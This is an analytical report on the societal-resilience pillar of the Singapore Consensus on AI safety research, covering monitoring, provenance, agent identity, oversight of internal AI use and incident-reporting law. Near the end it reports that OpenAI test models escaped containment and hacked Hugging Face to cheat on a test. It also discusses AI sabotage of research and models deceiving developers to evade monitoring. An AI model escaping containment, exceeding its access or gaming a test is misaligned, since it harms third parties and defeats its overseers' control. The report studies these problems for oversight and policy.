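# Ecosystem monitoring, incident response and societal resilience in the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research

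## What the Singapore Consensus is and what it says about AI in society

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is an annotated list of the technical problems that a large international group of researchers thinks most need work to make AI safe. The group published it in May 2025 and revised it in July 2026. Most of it concerns how to test individual AI systems, build them to behave as intended, and keep them under control once they are running. A smaller part deals with AI as it spreads through society. It covers how to know which systems are in use and for what, what should happen when one causes harm, and how institutions and the public can prepare for harm that isn't prevented. That part took up about three pages in 2025 and became one of the document's four main divisions in 2026.

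### Who wrote it, and how

Singapore's government started the process in December 2023 with the first Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI), whose participants drew up 12 questions about the technology's future. It narrowed the subject to safety for the second conference, a one-day meeting on 26 April 2025. According to SCAI, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, organised the meeting. In *Opening Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at Singapore Conference on AI*, Teo (2025), the minister for digital development, contrasted AI with aviation, healthcare and finance, where Singapore has long held high standards. She told participants that AI safety needed researchers because the science is still in its early stages and research often fails to reach the policy discussions that need it.

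The Singapore meeting came two months after the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the joint declaration of an AI summit in Paris. *There is a global consensus for AI safety despite Paris Summit backlash* (Davies, 2025) quotes Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who helped lead the Singapore work, as saying that the refusal had left a "misimpression that people don't agree about AI safety". OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta sent people to Singapore, and both Americans and Chinese took part.

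*The Singapore Consensus* (Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues, 2025) began as a consultation draft by an expert planning committee of eight, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and two professors from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The committee drew on the International AI Safety Report, an evidence survey chaired by Bengio, and on research agendas from companies, government institutes and academics. More than 100 participants from 11 countries then commented in writing and in person, over several rounds. The finished document appeared on 8 May, twelve days after the meeting. Such a quick process is good for collecting existing points of agreement but probably less suited to resolving disagreements.

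In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, IMDA officials described the Consensus as a living document that would change with the technology and with feedback from governments, industry and civil society. The revision came out of a second meeting on 18–19 May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, list a steering committee of 14. All eight members of the first committee remain, and the six new members include an IMDA official, two researchers from Shanghai laboratories and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. The contributors now include people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei. In 2025 the Chinese contributors came from universities and research institutes, and none came from the country's large technology companies.

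### From a corner of "control" to a pillar of its own

Both editions follow the engineering principle of defence in depth, which uses several safeguards in sequence so that later ones can catch what earlier ones miss. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues sorted the research into three layers. Risk assessment means finding out how severe and likely a harm is, so that developers can decide whether to go ahead. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to do that, and verifying the result. Control means monitoring a system after it is built and intervening when it misbehaves.

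The material on society was in the third layer of the 2025 edition. Section 3.1 covered monitoring and controlling individual systems, and section 3.2 extended the monitoring to the "AI ecosystem", meaning all models, hardware, AI-made content and users. Section 3.3, on societal resilience, was one five-sentence paragraph. Emergency preparedness had three sentences in section 3.1.2, between an entry on human overrides and a long passage on controlling AI more capable than people.

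The material fit awkwardly under "control", which in this sense requires someone in charge of a system who can switch it off or correct it. Nobody has that power over an economy full of other people's models. The 2026 edition takes the material out of "control" and makes societal resilience a fourth pillar, with three parts: ecosystem monitoring (4.1), incident response and resilience (4.2), and infrastructure and institutions for AI agents (4.3). An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over several steps with little human oversight. The 2026 edition also groups some topics differently.

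| Topic | Place in the 2025 edition | Place in the 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Watching for users who misuse a system | 3.1, monitoring of single systems | 4.1 |
| Tracking usage, hardware, and the origin of content and models | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI that developers use only in-house | no entry under control | 4.1 |
| Sharing reports of incidents | 3.2, under logging | 4.2 |
| Emergency preparedness | 3.1.2 | 4.2 |
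| Strengthening infrastructure against disruption | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Verifying the identity of AI agents | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The change to incident reporting is the most telling of these. The Singapore Consensus treated it as a by-product of keeping good logs in 2025, but groups it with the work of dealing with harm in 2026.

Casper and Mindermann say the new pillar is needed because growing misuse and malfunction show that "harm prevention efforts alone are insufficient". They cite cyberattacks, sexual images made of people without their consent, and a rise of more than 1,000% in the number of real vulnerabilities that new models have helped find in some critical software. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* also lists AI-enabled scams among the problems that had grown since the first edition.

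The 2026 edition supports two readings of the claim that prevention is "insufficient". Prevention may be technically limited, or developers may not be using it. The technical limit applies to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall a model once it is public. Casper and Mindermann put these models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the capability. If that lag holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model today will be available for unsupervised use within about a year, which leaves about that long to prepare. This is a strong argument for resilience. But the same edition also states that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that market incentives were too weak to make developers use them. In those cases, the more direct remedy would be to make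 developers use these methods, though resilience is still useful as a second best.

### Monitoring, response and resilience in one example

The 2026 edition uses "societal resilience" both as the name of the whole pillar, which includes monitoring, and in a narrower sense: the ability of a society to resist harm from AI, absorb it, recover from it and adapt. A wave of scam calls can illustrate how the narrower sense differs from related concepts. The example is close to the concerns of Singapore, the host. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange*, Teo (2026) put trust first among the country's concerns about AI because convincing fake audio and video now cost very little to make, and noted that criminals already impersonate voices.

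Suppose thousands of people get a call in which a cloned voice, apparently a daughter's or a brother's, begs for money after an accident. Each person knows about only one call, but ecosystem monitoring would reveal that the calls are connected. A company that sells synthetic voices might notice a cluster of new accounts producing nearly identical scripts, or a hidden mark in the recordings might identify the tool. If the scammers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company is monitoring its use, and investigators have to trace the model from the recordings. Monitoring does not stop the calls, but incident response and societal resilience rely on the information it provides.

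Incident response begins when somebody recognises the wave. Phone companies block numbers, banks freeze transfers and try to recover money, the voice company closes the accounts, and police forces in several countries compare their evidence. Much of this depends on reporting, which is a separate activity. If a bank doesn't report its losses, the next bank has to discover the trick for itself.

Resilience determines how much damage the calls do before any of that happens, or if it never does. Families are resilient if they hang up and call back on a number they know, and a bank is resilient if it holds every large first-time transfer for a day. These habits also work against human impersonators and scams that no one foresaw. IMDA's web page for the 2026 meeting encourages this kind of resilience with a banner that warns that scammers pose as IMDA officers, states that government officials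 never phone to ask for a money transfer, and mentions a helpline for advice.

The third part of the pillar applies if AI agents place the calls themselves. If agents had to present a verifiable identity, the phone company would have some way to trace a call to the person responsible. Scammers would prefer agents without a verifiable identity, so the requirement helps only if phone companies treat anonymous agents with suspicion. That requires common rules as well as a technical standard.

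### Areas of mutual interest

Most of the measures in the example require competitors to share information. The Consensus uses the term "area of mutual interest" for safety work that rivals can share without harming their own interests. Tegmark and colleagues illustrate it with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for the same orders but collaborate on safety information and standards. Competing aircraft manufacturers also voluntarily share data about accidents. The same reasoning applies to AI on the premise that no company or country gains when an AI system causes harm, since the damage reaches everyone. Tegmark told Davies that companies are keen to compare notes on safety and can do so without giving away their "secret sauce".

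The two editions define the term slightly differently. In 2025 it covered research and information that developers "would find it in their self-interest to share widely". In 2026 it covers work on which collaboration carries "minimal downside risks". The later claim is weaker and easier to defend, but it explains less about why a company would share. A company with little to lose may still not bother, particularly if sharing takes staff time and means disclosing something embarrassing.

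Both editions cite *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which compares the risks of cooperation in four areas of technical safety research and finds that they vary by area. For example, tests of whether a model could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons involve national security information that could leak to the other side. This is presumably why the Consensus describes only "certain" risk evaluations as shareable, along with certain verification mechanisms and risk-management standards. The 2026 edition also cites a paper whose title suggests a more ambitious version of this idea, *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025).

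In its material on society, the 2025 edition listed shared records of serious incidents and the assessment of developers' risk-management frameworks as areas for cooperation. The 2026 edition lists shared incident reporting and common protocols for AI agents. Its introduction still places the areas for cooperation in sections 1 to 3, wording kept from the 2025 edition, which had no section 4. Incident reporting has advanced the furthest. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot modelled on aviation incident reporting to a meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). AI companies may not be in a similar position to aircraft makers, however.

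### What kind of consensus it is

The writers looked for points of broad agreement and revised the text until the comments allowed them to present it as a consensus. There was no treaty or vote. Contributors to both editions speak in their individual capacities, so listing an OpenAI or Huawei employee does not commit either company to reporting incidents. Officials from British, Japanese, Korean and EU bodies contributed to both editions, but neither edition lists anyone from a US federal agency.

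The agreement also covers only technical research. Both editions exclude research on AI policy, and Casper and Mindermann call the 2026 edition a scientific consensus and "not a policy document", although it opens with several pages that sort the research by policy area. This restriction is easy to keep to for a topic such as testing models, but much harder in the fourth pillar. Researchers can design a format for incident reports, but somebody still has to decide who must file them, with whom, and what happens to a company that does not. The 2026 edition says that technical solutions will be "far from sufficient" without policy, and its conclusion asks governments for the reporting infrastructure that researchers would need.

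Both editions of the Singapore Consensus focus on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do, or be adapted to do, a wide range of tasks, such as language models and the agents built on them. The 2026 edition explicitly excludes narrow systems like self-driving cars, which have a long record of accidents to learn from.

The contributors agree that the listed problems deserve work, but they do not all agree on which should come first, as Casper and Mindermann acknowledge in their conclusion. This is a limitation for a list of priorities, and it may matter in practice because a funder with a fixed budget has to choose between, for example, better watermarks and better emergency plans. Teo told the 2026 meeting that there had been offers of funding for the research that the Consensus prioritises.

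The 2026 edition also acknowledges that its contributors drafted it in English and come from only some parts of the world, and that the conversation leaves out most of humanity, including an estimated 6.8 billion people who do not use generative AI and 3.7 billion who do not use the internet. Leaving these people out matters more for research on resilience than for research on how to test a model, which can perhaps be done without them, because someone who has never used AI can still get a phone call that uses a cloned voice.

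## Tracking AI systems, content and use across society

In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues wrote that ecosystem monitoring helps the rest of society oversee the AI field, much as system monitoring helps developers oversee their own products. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann added AI's impacts to what ecosystem monitoring should track. They also acknowledged that adversaries can get around most of the methods and that there are "large implementation gaps".

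Companies hold most of the raw information. A chatbot provider has the conversations, a cloud company has records of computing jobs, and a social network has the videos. What everyone else learns depends on what these companies look for and pass on.

### How people use AI

An AI company can sort its customers' conversations by task, count them, and publish the totals without publishing any conversation. Both editions of the Consensus cite the Anthropic Economic Index, which does this for Anthropic's Claude models. These totals can show which occupations use AI most, or whether a new use is spreading. But they cover only one company's customers and miss anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine.

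Privacy further limits the usage figures that AI companies can publish. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and employers. A company can protect its customers by withholding any category with few users, but the rare categories are often the ones that matter for safety. For example, if a company withheld every category with fewer than 1,000 users, a category of 100 people planning cyberattacks would not appear in its figures.

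In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues expected AI providers to draw lessons from usage data. Casper and Mindermann assign this work to researchers, and ask for infrastructure for sharing insights and for tools that turn usage data into findings about AI's effects. Companies would presumably have to share more information than they do now.

Public data is an alternative. Casper and Mindermann cite a 2026 study in which Dai and colleagues analysed posts on r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum. Discussion of attachment to chatbots and emotional dependence on them rose sharply nearly six months before mainstream journalists first reported the problem. The researchers needed no company's permission, and six months' warning is useful, but they were looking back at a problem that was already known. Someone reading the forum at the time would have had to pick out this trend from many others, most of which probably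 came to nothing. People who post about ChatGPT on Reddit are also unrepresentative of its users.

### Finding the few users who mean harm

User monitoring looks for individuals, rather than the trends that aggregate data shows. It resembles the "know-your-customer" checks banks use to establish who their clients are. The 2025 edition covered malicious users. The 2026 edition moved the topic from the monitoring of single systems to ecosystem monitoring and added vulnerable users, whom a chatbot might harm psychologically.

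Both editions describe the same two difficulties. Security researchers who attack a model to find its flaws ("red-teaming") look much like criminals, so a strict filter can obstruct useful work. Criminals can also spread their activity over several accounts and disguise their requests.

When malicious users are rare, even an accurate detector can also flag mostly innocent people. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 100 are malicious, and its detector flags 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. That produces 99 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about 1% of the flagged users are malicious. A perfect detection rate would add just one more correct alarm. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would reduce the false alarms to about 100, so roughly half of the flags would be correct.

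This is why both editions call for methods with a low false positive rate. How low the rate needs to be depends on what the company does when a user is flagged. If it closes accounts automatically, the detector in the example would shut out about 100 innocent people for every malicious one. If it shows a possibly vulnerable user a helpline number, a false alarm does very little harm. A second detector can also help. If it is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, about half of the users flagged by both will be malicious. But the mistakes are unlikely to be fully independent, since a security researcher flagged by one detector will probably be flagged by the other.

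User monitoring has had at least one prominent success. In September 2025, Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with Claude, and it published an account of what it called the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. Casper and Mindermann cite the case as an example of user monitoring and incident response. Elsewhere they describe it as misuse of the model for "a largely automated set of cyber attacks", which suggests that the attackers made some progress before Anthropic stopped them.

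The case shows that a provider can catch a serious operation, but not how many operations providers miss, because an undetected campaign produces no report. Casper and Mindermann also want researchers to develop ways to monitor groups of AI agents, so that companies can detect coordinated campaigns in which each agent's work looks harmless.

### Where content comes from

Provenance is evidence of where a piece of content or a model came from. For content, the Consensus describes three techniques:

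| Technique | How it works | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Software looks for statistical traces of AI generation | It can make mistakes in both directions, and new generators may leave different traces |
| Watermark | The generator hides a pattern in the text, image, sound or video | Editing can remove the pattern, and many generators add none |
| Metadata | The generator attaches a label to the file that states its origin | Anyone can strip the label, for example by taking a screenshot |

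To watermark text, a generator can use a secret key before choosing each word to split its vocabulary at random into two halves, then favour words from one half. Readers are unlikely to notice, but someone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words of unwatermarked text, about 100 would belong to the favoured half by chance, with a standard deviation of 7, so a count of 140 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Rewriting watermarked text brings the count back towards 100, so a low count doesn't show whether a person or an AI wrote the text.

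Casper and Mindermann, like Tegmark and colleagues, defend these imperfect methods by comparing them to fingerprints, which are useful in forensic science even though criminals can avoid leaving them. This is a fair reply to anyone who would reject a method because a determined adversary can beat it, since many wrongdoers are careless and investigators can combine a weak clue with others.

Unlike a person's fingerprint, a watermark exists only if a developer chooses to add it. Classifiers are closer to fingerprinting, since they look for traces that the generator leaves anyway. The comparison therefore fails on the point that Casper and Mindermann themselves consider the largest barrier for content provenance, which is "simply standardization and integration into applications". The 2025 edition had asked for more reliable methods and for their integration into products, without ranking the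 two.

Wider adoption of watermarks can matter more than making them reliable. As a rough example, suppose that 60% of AI-made images come from generators that add watermarks, and that 90% of those watermarks survive. Investigators could then identify 54% of AI-made images. Indestructible watermarks would raise this to 60%, while raising adoption to 90% would raise it to 81%. These figures are too optimistic for deliberate abuse, because someone who wants to deceive people can use a generator that doesn't add watermarks.

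Sexual deepfakes show the limits of watermarks and labels. Casper and Mindermann cite an estimate by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, that photorealistic AI videos appearing to show child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. They also cite UNICEF's finding that 1.2 million children in 11 countries disclosed that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year. They attribute the growth in such material to open models that can make video deepfakes and to commercial providers without effective safeguards. These developers are the least likely to add a durable watermark. A "made by AI" label also does little for a child in such a video, because the harm doesn't depend on viewers believing the video is real. Provenance data could still help investigators find the tool and whoever supplied it.

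### Where models come from

People download open-weight models, train them further ("fine-tuning"), rename them and publish the result. Researchers who study model provenance try to recover this history so that they can find out which original model a harmful one descends from.

Some methods of identifying a model only require sending it questions. A developer can train its model to give an odd, specific answer to a secret phrase, and later test a suspect model with that phrase. Biases in word choice, like those in the text watermark, can also identify a model. Other methods place a pattern in the model's parameters, or weights, and require access to the file that contains them.

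Researchers can also infer a model's ancestry without a watermark. Training normally starts from random numbers, so two models trained separately should have unrelated weights, while a fine-tuned copy usually keeps much of its parent's structure. Comparing weights can therefore show whether two models are related and, unlike watermarking, doesn't rely on developers to cooperate in advance. The comparison is less informative when somebody has trained a model from scratch on another model's answers, since the two need not have related weights.

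Casper and Mindermann ask for research on how well watermarks survive fine-tuning, and for larger-scale studies of model ancestry. The practical value will depend on what evidence investigators have. Police with a recording of a scam call have the model's output and perhaps nothing else, so they can't compare weights until they find the machine running the model. Even then, the comparison identifies the model but not the person who used it.

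### Chips and cloud computing

Training and running the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips, most of them in data centres. Chips are easier to find than software. Cloud companies can see who rents computing power, where and how much, and researchers can study how chips are distributed, including through illegal sales.

Hardware can also produce evidence about its own use. In the design Casper and Mindermann describe, a trusted chip issues an attestation, a verifiable statement about who is running what, where and how much. Confidential computing keeps the job secret from the cloud company unless the customer chooses to share the attestation. Two rival countries could in principle confirm that they were both keeping to an agreement without revealing their models, which is why the Consensus treats this as an area of mutual interest. Engineers still have to make the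 mechanisms efficient and build them into existing infrastructure.

The 2025 edition covered mechanisms built into chips in its discussion of monitoring and controlling single systems. The 2026 edition also includes them in ecosystem monitoring, but keeps an entry on them in section 3.1. Tegmark and colleagues had suggested that chips could block or halt jobs that fail an authentication check. The 2026 entries on hardware focus instead on observing and verifying.

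Hardware monitoring works best for large projects. It misses small models on home computers, and it misses smuggled chips unless somebody traces them. The amount of computing also reveals little about its purpose, because a medical model and a hacking model can require similar resources.

### Agents and the records they leave

A website that receives a request from an AI agent may want to know which agent sent it and for whom. Cryptographic signatures can establish which agent sent it. The agent's developer publishes one key and keeps a matching one secret. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the website checks the signature against the published key. According to Casper and Mindermann, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its web requests this way, and the internet company Cloudflare uses parts of the same standard to verify agents.

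An agent needs a further credential to show whom it is acting for and what that person has authorised it to do. The credential should cover a limited task and expire after a limited time, and the agent should not be able to pass it on. This gets complicated when an agent creates dozens of short-lived helpers or keeps working after its user logs off. China's internet regulator has proposed a central platform where people could look up an agent's developer, capabilities and certification.

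These systems make cooperative agents easier to recognise, but don't compel other agents to cooperate. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026), which Casper and Mindermann cite, found that some popular agent systems do not respect norms such as robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors where on a website they may go. Following robots.txt requires no new technology, so a lack of research can't explain this failure. As with the scam calls, the common identity protocols the Consensus asks for will help only if websites are warier of unidentified agents. Reputation systems and markets for agents could add other incentives.

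Logs record what each identified actor did. The 2026 edition no longer lists logging under ecosystem monitoring and instead covers it in a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Logging is now mainly something an organisation does for its own agents, so it has moved in the opposite direction to user monitoring.

The companion report recommends recording an agent's inputs, tool use, results and, where possible, its reasoning, including plans it rejected. Developers can link the entries cryptographically so that later changes can be detected. Detailed logs are a security risk because they may contain private information and attract attackers. When agents from several companies work together, the companion report assigns the job of combining their separate records into one to whoever runs the system that coordinates them.

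### AI inside the companies that build it

The most important addition in 2026 concerns AI that developers use in-house. Casper and Mindermann write that companies first use their most capable models internally, without external oversight, and now also use them to build new models and check their safety. Internal systems could also analyse sensitive data or profile users.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that this is hard to see because internal use, unlike a public release, doesn't produce signals that outsiders can observe. Most of the methods above rely on outside customers to monitor, published content to trace or a downloadable model to examine, and internal use provides none of these. A cloud provider might notice a large computing job, but not that an AI system had designed it.

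The companies' own figures suggest that they use AI widely in research and development. According to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield's *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic reported that in August 2026 Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development work, and that AI at least collaborates in more than 90%. "Leads" means that the model completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI divided its coding agents' activity into six phases of research. Use of the agents increased between January and August 2026, but they rarely did high-level planning.

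*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of the extent and effects of automating AI research and development. Its central concept is the oversight gap, the difference between the oversight that research needs and the oversight it gets. For example, if a company makes 1,000 changes to its code each week and staff can review 900, 100 go unreviewed. If AI triples the number of changes and staff can still review only 900, 2,100 go unreviewed. Better AI tools for checking code could narrow the gap, so automation does not necessarily make oversight worse.

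Six of the measures give an idea of the range:

| Measure | What the company would record | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capital share | Computing costs as a share of all research spending | It also rises if chips become more expensive |
| Researchers' time | Hours spent on each activity, including oversight | Tracking software intrudes on staff privacy |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take, and the human approval each needs | Every team has to keep its list current |
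| Oversight tests | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the company's checks catch | Staged attempts may be unrealistic |
| Defect reviews | Share of AI-made work with defects, by level of oversight | Defects may emerge late |
| Subversion incidents | Number and severity of AI attempts to undermine real research | Undetected attempts do not count |

No single measure is reliable enough. A rise in capital share could have many causes, but the rise would be good reason to worry if AI also had a larger part in important decisions and more of its work turned out to be defective. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive figures, perhaps publishing only totals for the industry. Outside researchers could use public sources to estimate staff numbers and the distribution of computing.

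Bodkin and colleagues object that these measures lack a threshold for stopping. Anthropic and OpenAI have published similar figures, but neither has set a level at which it would limit automation. The figures also don't measure whether staff understand the work they approve. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They propose that independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of research, without AI help, and that the work stop if nobody can explain it. This would provide a clear rule, but no company has tried it, and the grading is immature. Some of the 25 AI researchers in a survey that Bodkin and colleagues cite doubted that anyone could define effective red lines for automated research, and one argued that a more concrete line would be less related to the underlying danger.

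It is also unclear whether to trust a company's own estimates. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's account of how its Claude Mythos model affected its staff's work. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take a roughly fortyfold productivity gain, about ten times the gain it observed. Redwood guesses that making researchers' work about five times faster would be enough. The same productivity figure could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on which estimate is right.

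Independent access can help settle such disputes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from inside between August and October 2026, using internal data, test scores of unreleased models and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by assisting researchers rather than working autonomously. It would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one. This range is wide despite METR's access, and people outside the company presumably cannot estimate the pace more precisely.

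Casper and Mindermann want secure infrastructure to keep authorities informed about internal systems that meet the thresholds for regulatory requirements. This depends on suitable regulations, and Kwon and Casper found that rules vary widely in whether they cover internal deployment. If a law applies only when a company puts a system on the market, it may never cover a model that stays in-house, however capable the model is.

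## Reporting AI incidents and learning from them

Monitoring can reveal a failure to the company running an AI system, but others can't learn from it until someone reports it. In 2025, Tegmark and colleagues suggested that companies and countries share and jointly collect information about "serious AI incidents", using logs of what AI systems had done. They also asked for research on how to report and respond to incidents quickly without creating new vulnerabilities. In 2026, Casper and Mindermann asked companies and governments to develop "incident reporting and response strategies". In their notes for policymakers, they also included shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI, and clear processes for raising concerns inside organisations.

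Neither edition's passage on reporting specifies which incidents are serious enough to report, who should receive the reports, or how soon, though no reporting system can run without these details.

### What counts as an incident

The most widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It covers any event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes damage to people's health, property, communities or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the OECD's definition of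 an incident with several others.

Suppose a language model drafting prescriptions for a hospital writes a dose ten times too high. If a patient takes it and falls ill, that is an incident. If a pharmacist catches the mistake first, it is a near miss. The OECD's definition of an incident excludes near misses, but its definition of a hazard could cover them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) instead uses "hazard" for a condition of the system itself. In this example, that is the model's tendency to misplace decimal points, which exists before anyone asks it for a prescription.

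The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" more narrowly, as one that leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The patient's illness might not qualify, and the problem the pharmacist caught certainly would not.

Leaving out near misses loses a lot of information. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures are distributed similarly, a system that collects only reports of serious harm will miss most of the chances to learn.

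### What the public databases can show

Two public databases try to record AI incidents of every kind. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes how each one works.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reports | Public submissions, mostly news articles | Clusters of articles from a news platform |
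| Selection | Human editors | Language models |
| One entry | One event, including a near miss, or sometimes a group of related events | One event, though articles more than four days apart may become separate entries |
| Size in mid-2026 | 1,460 incidents | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards |
| Particular weakness | 123 named contributors supplied 84% of submissions | Many duplicates and general stories about trends |

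A third, the AIAAIC Repository, also accepts public submissions. It covers events that cause or could cause harm, but only once they become public.

All three depend on what people notice and publicise. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, record it and tell someone, and then the report has to be found and judged relevant to the database. If half of the remaining cases passed each of these six stages, fewer than 2% would reach the database. Dramatic events in English-speaking countries are the most likely to be included, while less noticeable harms elsewhere, such as a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes, may never appear.

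A count drawn from news also can't give the rate of harm, because it combines three quantities:

recorded incidents = uses of AI × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The number of reported AI incidents can rise because people use AI more, because AI has become more dangerous, or because journalists have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these causes for incidents in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged it or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

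They then estimated the real totals from OpenAI's figures and data on chatbot use. Harmful responses rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, but the relevant conversations tripled from 4 million to 12 million, so the share with harmful responses fell from 60% to 33%. The database entries did not reliably show either trend.

The estimates are rough because they apply ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot and take failure rates from OpenAI's tests on challenging conversations. Ordinary conversations may go better. The researchers' model gave only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. Even so, the method shows that a better reporting system would need usage data from companies as well as more reports.

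### Choices in designing a reporting system

Wei and Heim studied incident reporting in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, and identified seven choices in designing a reporting system. A designer has to decide whether the purpose is to learn from failures or to hold someone accountable; who submits and receives reports; whether to cover safety, security or rights; and whether to include near misses and underlying flaws as well as actual harm. The designer also has to decide whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what the recipient does with a report, from sharing it to penalising the company.

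The purpose of an incident reporting system constrains most of its other design choices. People are less likely to volunteer their mistakes to an agency that can fine them, so a system meant for learning usually includes a promise not to punish them. A system meant for accountability needs legal duties and a regulator. Wei and Heim found few systems that serve both purposes, and suggest that governments may need separate ones.

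A mandatory system also needs a precise threshold for reporting. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their cybersecurity reporting laws, and companies did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

Users may know things that developers don't. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. But users rarely report problems to the government. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who reported a faulty product told the retailer or service provider, and 10% told a public authority. A government that relies on a public hotline will probably hear much less than the companies do.

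### What the law requires

By late 2026, the EU and California had the most developed duties for the companies that build the most capable models.

| Law | Who reports | What they report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents and possible remedies | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
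| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incidents" | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if death or serious injury is imminent |

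The EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models sets more specific time limits than Article 55. It also asks developers of systemic-risk models to collect data after release, though Mengesha and colleagues note that the code doesn't specify how to analyse the data.

The AI Office can enforce these rules. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026), it prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" but can also demand information, test models, order corrective measures and, in serious cases, ask a developer to withdraw a model.

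SB 53 covers four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is tampering with or theft of a model's weights, and the second is loss of control of a model, but these count only if someone is killed or injured as a result. The third is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised. The fourth, which requires no actual harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such deception. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), New York and Illinois will use essentially the same definition from the start of 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline.

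Since 2023, China has required generative AI services to give users a way to report problems. The services must also report illegal content to the government.

None of the EU, Californian or New York rules require authorities to publish the reports they receive. An unpublished report might help a regulator investigate one company without helping others avoid the same mistake.

### The breach of Hugging Face

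In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to cheat on the test. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its monitor, labels this an incident and states that nobody stole customer data.

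California officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. This is unsurprising given the text of SB 53. OpenAI had arguably lost control of its models, but no one was hurt. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, but escaping from a test doesn't necessarily involve deceiving the developer, and the clause also requires a material increase in catastrophic risk.

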